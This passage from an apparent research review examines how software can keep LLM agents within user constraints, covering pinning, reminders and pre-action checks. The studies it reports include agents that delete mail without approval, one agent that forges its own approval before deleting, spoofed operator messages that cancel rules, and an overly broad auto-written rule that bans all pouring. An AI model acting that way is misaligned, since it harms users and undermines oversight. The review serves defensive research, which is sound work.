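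None of the episodes involved compaction, and the conversation always contained Alice's cancellation. The experiment therefore shows that a ledger can help a model that overlooks something in its context, but not that a ledger can preserve a rule that a summary has dropped. A ledger might well do that if the software stores it separately and displays it again at every step, but it would protect only the rules that the agent had already recorded correctly.

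The experiment also concerned promises to do something, whereas the most important instruction in the inbox is a prohibition, so a different error matters more. If the assistant overlooks the user's permission to delete, it asks again and the user loses a few seconds. If it takes a colleague's "those can go" as a release, it deletes the user's mail. The ledger reduced the first kind of error but, without a rule about releases, increased the second. For "delete nothing until I approve", an assistant with a ledger but no such rule could be more dangerous than one without a ledger.

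A written ledger at least makes the mistake visible before the assistant acts on it. Each entry can record who caused the change, and a program could check whether that person has standing to make it. If the assistant marked the ban on deletions as released "by Bob", the program could reject the change and ask the user. The program should take the name from the original message, because an assistant that misunderstands a release may also record the wrong person.

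## Do restating and enforcing constraints prevent violations?

Even an accurate record of a user's constraints prevents violations only if software acts on it. The software can restate a constraint in the agent's context, which requires only the constraint's wording, but the model may still violate it. It can also check each action and block those that break a constraint. This does not depend on the model's compliance, but someone has to define the forbidden action precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

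### Repeating the rules every few turns

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but none of the trials tested it. Each interval marks the estimated turn at which the model obeys a ban on bullet points only half the time, so a user who cares about a rule would want to repeat it much sooner. The estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 5 to 10.5 turns for Qwen and 5 to 16.7 for Mistral, and they depend on what else is in the context. With 20 extra tool descriptions, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10% of reports at turn 5.

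Some evidence suggests that repeating a rule helps. When a model broke a rule in Zhu and Yuan's study, the researchers restated it and told the model to resume following it. The models then recovered fully in 49 of 79 cases (62%). Most of the models could already recite the rule they had broken, so a reminder seems to do more than supply missing information. It may work partly by placing the rule close to where the model writes its next answer.

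### Restoring rules after compaction

Wang and colleagues tested whether restating a rule right after compaction prevents violations. In their laboratory inbox, they resumed each session twice from the same summary and mailbox, and in one version the first message after compaction repeated the instruction not to act without permission. Agents deleted mail without approval in 13 of 100 sessions with this reminder and 30 of 100 without it.

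In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user to confirm while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The reminder's effect may have worn off, because it appeared only once and the agent could then work through tens of thousands of tokens.

Chen had better results with constraint pinning, in which the software keeps a rule word for word outside the text being compacted and puts it back after every compaction. None of the seven models broke a pinned rule in 189 episodes, whereas they broke 30% of rules after ordinary compaction. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing someone inside the company, when the rule was pinned, compared with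 90% when it was in the full history but not pinned.

The difference between 13% and 0% probably comes more from the tasks and models than from the method. Chen's agents made a single decision soon after reading the pinned rule, while Wang and colleagues' agent worked through an inbox with a delete tool available at every step. Chen's result is strong evidence that restoring a rule works for the next decision, but weaker evidence that it works over a whole day's work.

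Chen also found a simpler protection. A compactor that always kept the oldest turn along with the newest ones caused no violations, because the rule was in the oldest turn. This would preserve an instruction given in the first turn, but not one the user adds much later.

### Finding the rules to restore

Each of Chen's scenarios had a known rule to pin, but in an ordinary conversation the software has to find the rules first. Pinning also requires a rule the software can quote, which excludes constraints the user only implies. To find the rules, Wang and colleagues used their small extractor model, which had found 93% of planted constraints. The software stores the extractor's list separately and adds it after the summary.

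The researchers tested compliance by asking questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied.

| Type of history | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction | After compaction, with extracted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 46.1 | 65.1 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 49.1 | 70.7 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 51.2 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

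Compaction reduced compliance, but models complied far more often with a summary and the extracted list than with the full history. In the full history, the rule was in the first message, about 100,000 tokens before the question. This suggests that software should restate important rules even when they are still in the context.

The test puts the list immediately before the question, which is the best possible position. It offers only two answers, so a model that ignored the rule would still comply about half the time. But in a separate test where gpt-oss-120b could write freely or call tools, compliance was 99.7% when the rule came right after the summary. The extractor took at most about 13 seconds to process the user's messages in a history of 100,000 tokens.

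Users can also make summaries more likely to keep a constraint, although not by much. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised retention in gpt-oss-120b's summaries of tool-use histories from 9.1% to 22.0%. Repeating a constraint in several messages also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

### When the user changes a rule

The repair that Zhu and Yuan call structured state anchoring combines a reminder with a check on the answer. At every turn, the software lists the active constraints before the user's message. It also rewrites each constraint as a testable condition and, if an answer fails a test, asks the model to try again, up to twice.

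The table shows the percentage of answers at turn 12 that both addressed the question and obeyed the constraint.

| Model | No repair | Reminder | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |

The model with the most room to improve gained the most, 24.4 points, and Gemini still failed more than a fifth of the time. Zhu and Yuan estimate that the block of constraints accounts for 62% of the improvement, the testable wording for 14%, and checking and retrying for the remaining 24%. The block alone increases token use by about 13%. The full method used 18% more tokens for GPT-5.4 and 47% more for Gemini, which also took about twice as long to respond because it needed more retries.

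These gains apply to constraints that do not change. Zhu and Yuan also tested seven models in five conversations where the user revised or revoked a rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the software kept showing them the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35 (74.3%). In one conversation, for example, the user changed the required last word of each answer from END to DONE, and a model that was still shown the old rule continued to write END.

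With an up-to-date block, no model followed the old rule, and 34 of 35 answers were correct, compared with 33 of 35 without any block. An accurate reminder could improve almost nothing in these short conversations, but an outdated one did great harm. The sample is small, but the difference between 1 and 26 is too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing revoked ones. The conversations in their main tests never revoked a rule, so the high compliance figures do not reflect this risk.

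### Checking an action before it runs

A reminder may persuade an agent not to delete an email. A check before the deletion works even if the agent has forgotten or misread the rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such checks. A rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to test and what to do if they are all true. In this language, the inbox assistant's first instruction might look like this:

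```
rule @delete_needs_approval
trigger DeleteEmail
check !approved_by_user
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent deletes an email, the software runs a function called "approved_by_user". If the function finds no approval, the software pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a different action or ask the model to reconsider. The rule is short, but someone has to write the function that recognises an approval.

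Such a rule would have prevented all 13 failures that remained after the reminder in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the agent had only one tool that could delete mail. Outside a laboratory, the rule would also have to cover scripts and bulk commands.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs code. The rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run in response to risky requests. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the request asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. Even so, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in one category. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

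In tests of a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results are for well-fitted rules. The checks took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. The larger burden is on the user's attention. If an assistant asked separately about each of forty deletions, its user would soon click "yes" without reading.

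Rules written by a language model were less reliable. With rules from OpenAI's o1, the system caught 87% of the risky code and prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations by a simulated car. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives that figure as the precision, the share of alarms that were correct. Since it reports a recall of 70.96%, the figure is probably only the precision, and the rules missed more than a quarter of the risks. Some rules were too narrow and covered only the files named in their examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A user who asked for "no careless deletions" might likewise get an assistant that could never delete anything.

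### Rules about order and unfinished duties

Many constraints depend on what happened earlier. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates this with two runs that end in the same answer, though the agent searched for evidence first in only one of them. Checking the whole sequence of tool calls can therefore enforce "search the web before answering" where checking the answer alone could not.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies the same temporal rules while an agent runs and when someone examines the log afterwards. During a run, the software blocks an action only if no later event could repair the violation. For example, it blocks the agent from deleting a message before approval. If a rule requires a summary, the rule stays pending while the agent can still send one, and fails only if the session ends without it. The method was competitive with language model judges in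 four sets of tests, and each check was orders of magnitude faster. However, blocking forbidden actions does not make an agent perform required ones.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also blocking the agent from finishing too early. Its software translates a written manual, such as a company's travel policy, into temporal rules and tracks "open duties", obligations that apply but that the agent has not yet fulfilled. An agent that has to book a trip cannot declare itself done until the software detects a confirmed booking. For the inbox assistant, the software would keep the task open until Alice's summary appeared in the outgoing mail.

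When the software blocks a call, it also suggests a next step. Anand and colleagues found that without a suggestion, a blocked agent can keep repeating the forbidden call and never finish its task. In their travel example, an agent must check the distance between two cities before booking, and if it tries to book first, the software suggests the distance check. The method improved compliance in eight kinds of work, and small open-weight models using it complied more often than proprietary models without it.

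The translation can still be wrong. One language model writes the rules, another invents test cases, and the two revise their work until they agree or run out of attempts. Agreement is some evidence that the rules match the manual, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out requirements that both models missed. The work of building the rules is also easiest to justify for a manual that a company uses repeatedly. A user's instructions for one inbox may apply only for an afternoon, so a few simple rules would usually be more practical.

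### Why tools are easier to police than style

The software can inspect a tool call's name and arguments before the call runs. It can also enforce a word limit by sending back an overlong draft for shortening.

No simple test can check whether a reply follows an instruction like "Keep it professional." A language model could judge each draft, but a judge as accurate as the one in the earlier example would block 49 acceptable replies along with 18 bad ones. For style instructions, reminding the assistant before it writes is probably more useful than blocking drafts afterwards, because a reminder does no harm when the reply would have been acceptable without it.

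*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, points out that standard temporal logics treat a property as either satisfied or not, whereas the safety of a language model agent is probabilistic. A program can still block an individual call, but no rule can guarantee that the agent will eventually write a good summary. A program that refuses to let the agent finish until it has emailed Alice can ensure only that she receives some email or that the task stays open.

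### What a commitment record would add

Each repair depends on facts that the life cycle of a commitment already includes.

| Repair | What the software needs to know | How the commitment's state helps |
|---|---|---|
| Restate or pin a rule | Its current wording | Remove it once the commitment is satisfied or terminated |
| Check a draft | A test for the rule | Stop testing when the user lifts the limit |
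| Block a tool call | The action, its target and any approval | Block while the prohibition is detached |
| Keep the agent from finishing | Which duties remain open | Require only duties that are still detached |

Knowing when a rule has ended matters most for requirements. If the software keeps restating a prohibition that the user has lifted, the assistant asks for permission it already has. If the software keeps restating a cancelled request to email Alice, the assistant may send an email the user no longer wants. Software that blocks the assistant from finishing until it has met every requirement would be worse, because the assistant would have to send the cancelled email before it could stop.

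The record could also supply better reminders than the user's original sentence. Suppose the user has approved deleting forty of two hundred messages. Repeating "delete nothing until I approve" could make the assistant ignore those approvals, while omitting it would leave the other 160 messages unprotected. A reminder based on each commitment's current status could list the forty approved messages and repeat the prohibition for the rest.

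The software must also check who gave an approval. When Chen added a recent message that claimed the operator's authority and cancelled the pinned rule, agents broke the rule in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rule as one that conversation could not override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that a model cannot reliably tell a real change from a false one when both are only text in its context, so real changes need a separate, trusted channel. For an inbox, this could be an approval button that only the user can press. The program would record which messages the user approved and ignore approvals that appear in incoming mail or in the agent's own output. It would therefore have ignored the approval that an agent wrote for itself in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

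### Does pinning every rule work?

Pinning 100 rules of about 47 tokens each would take up 4,700 tokens, less than half a percent of a million-token window, so space is not the main obstacle. The number of rules that apply to the same step probably matters more than the total. Chen also pinned a rule among 15 unrelated ones, and the agents still never broke it, but only one of those rules applied to the request. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, models failed when all 80 rules applied to one essay.

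Zhu and Yuan's test of two simultaneous constraints is too small to settle the question. Of 34 answers, 26 (76.5%) met both constraints. All five of Gemini's answers failed, while the other models succeeded in 26 of 29 (90%), close to their usual rate with one constraint.

A commitment record could limit how many rules are displayed at once. The instruction about Alice's summary does not take effect until the sorting ends, so the software could wait until then to restate it. Waiting works less well for rules that affect planning. If the assistant must report how many messages it received from each sender, it needs to know this before it starts sorting. Checks on tool calls avoid the problem of displaying too many rules because each check takes only milliseconds and the model does not have to remember them.

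Conflicting instructions are harder to handle. Suppose the user wants Alice to have her summary within an hour but later adds that no email may go out until the user has read it. If the user is away for two hours, the assistant cannot obey both instructions. Pinning both leaves the choice to the model, and Lee and colleagues' agents often broke a rule when they could not finish a task otherwise. Blocking emails the user has not read would make the summary late, and refusing to let the assistant finish would keep it waiting.

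Software can search formal rules for contradictions in advance, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* includes such an analysis. But these two instructions do not in themselves contradict each other, since the user might read the draft at once. Anand and colleagues model a run as a game between the agent and its environment, which could in principle show that the outcome depends on the user's reply. When the user adds the second instruction, the program could then ask which one takes priority if no reply comes in time.
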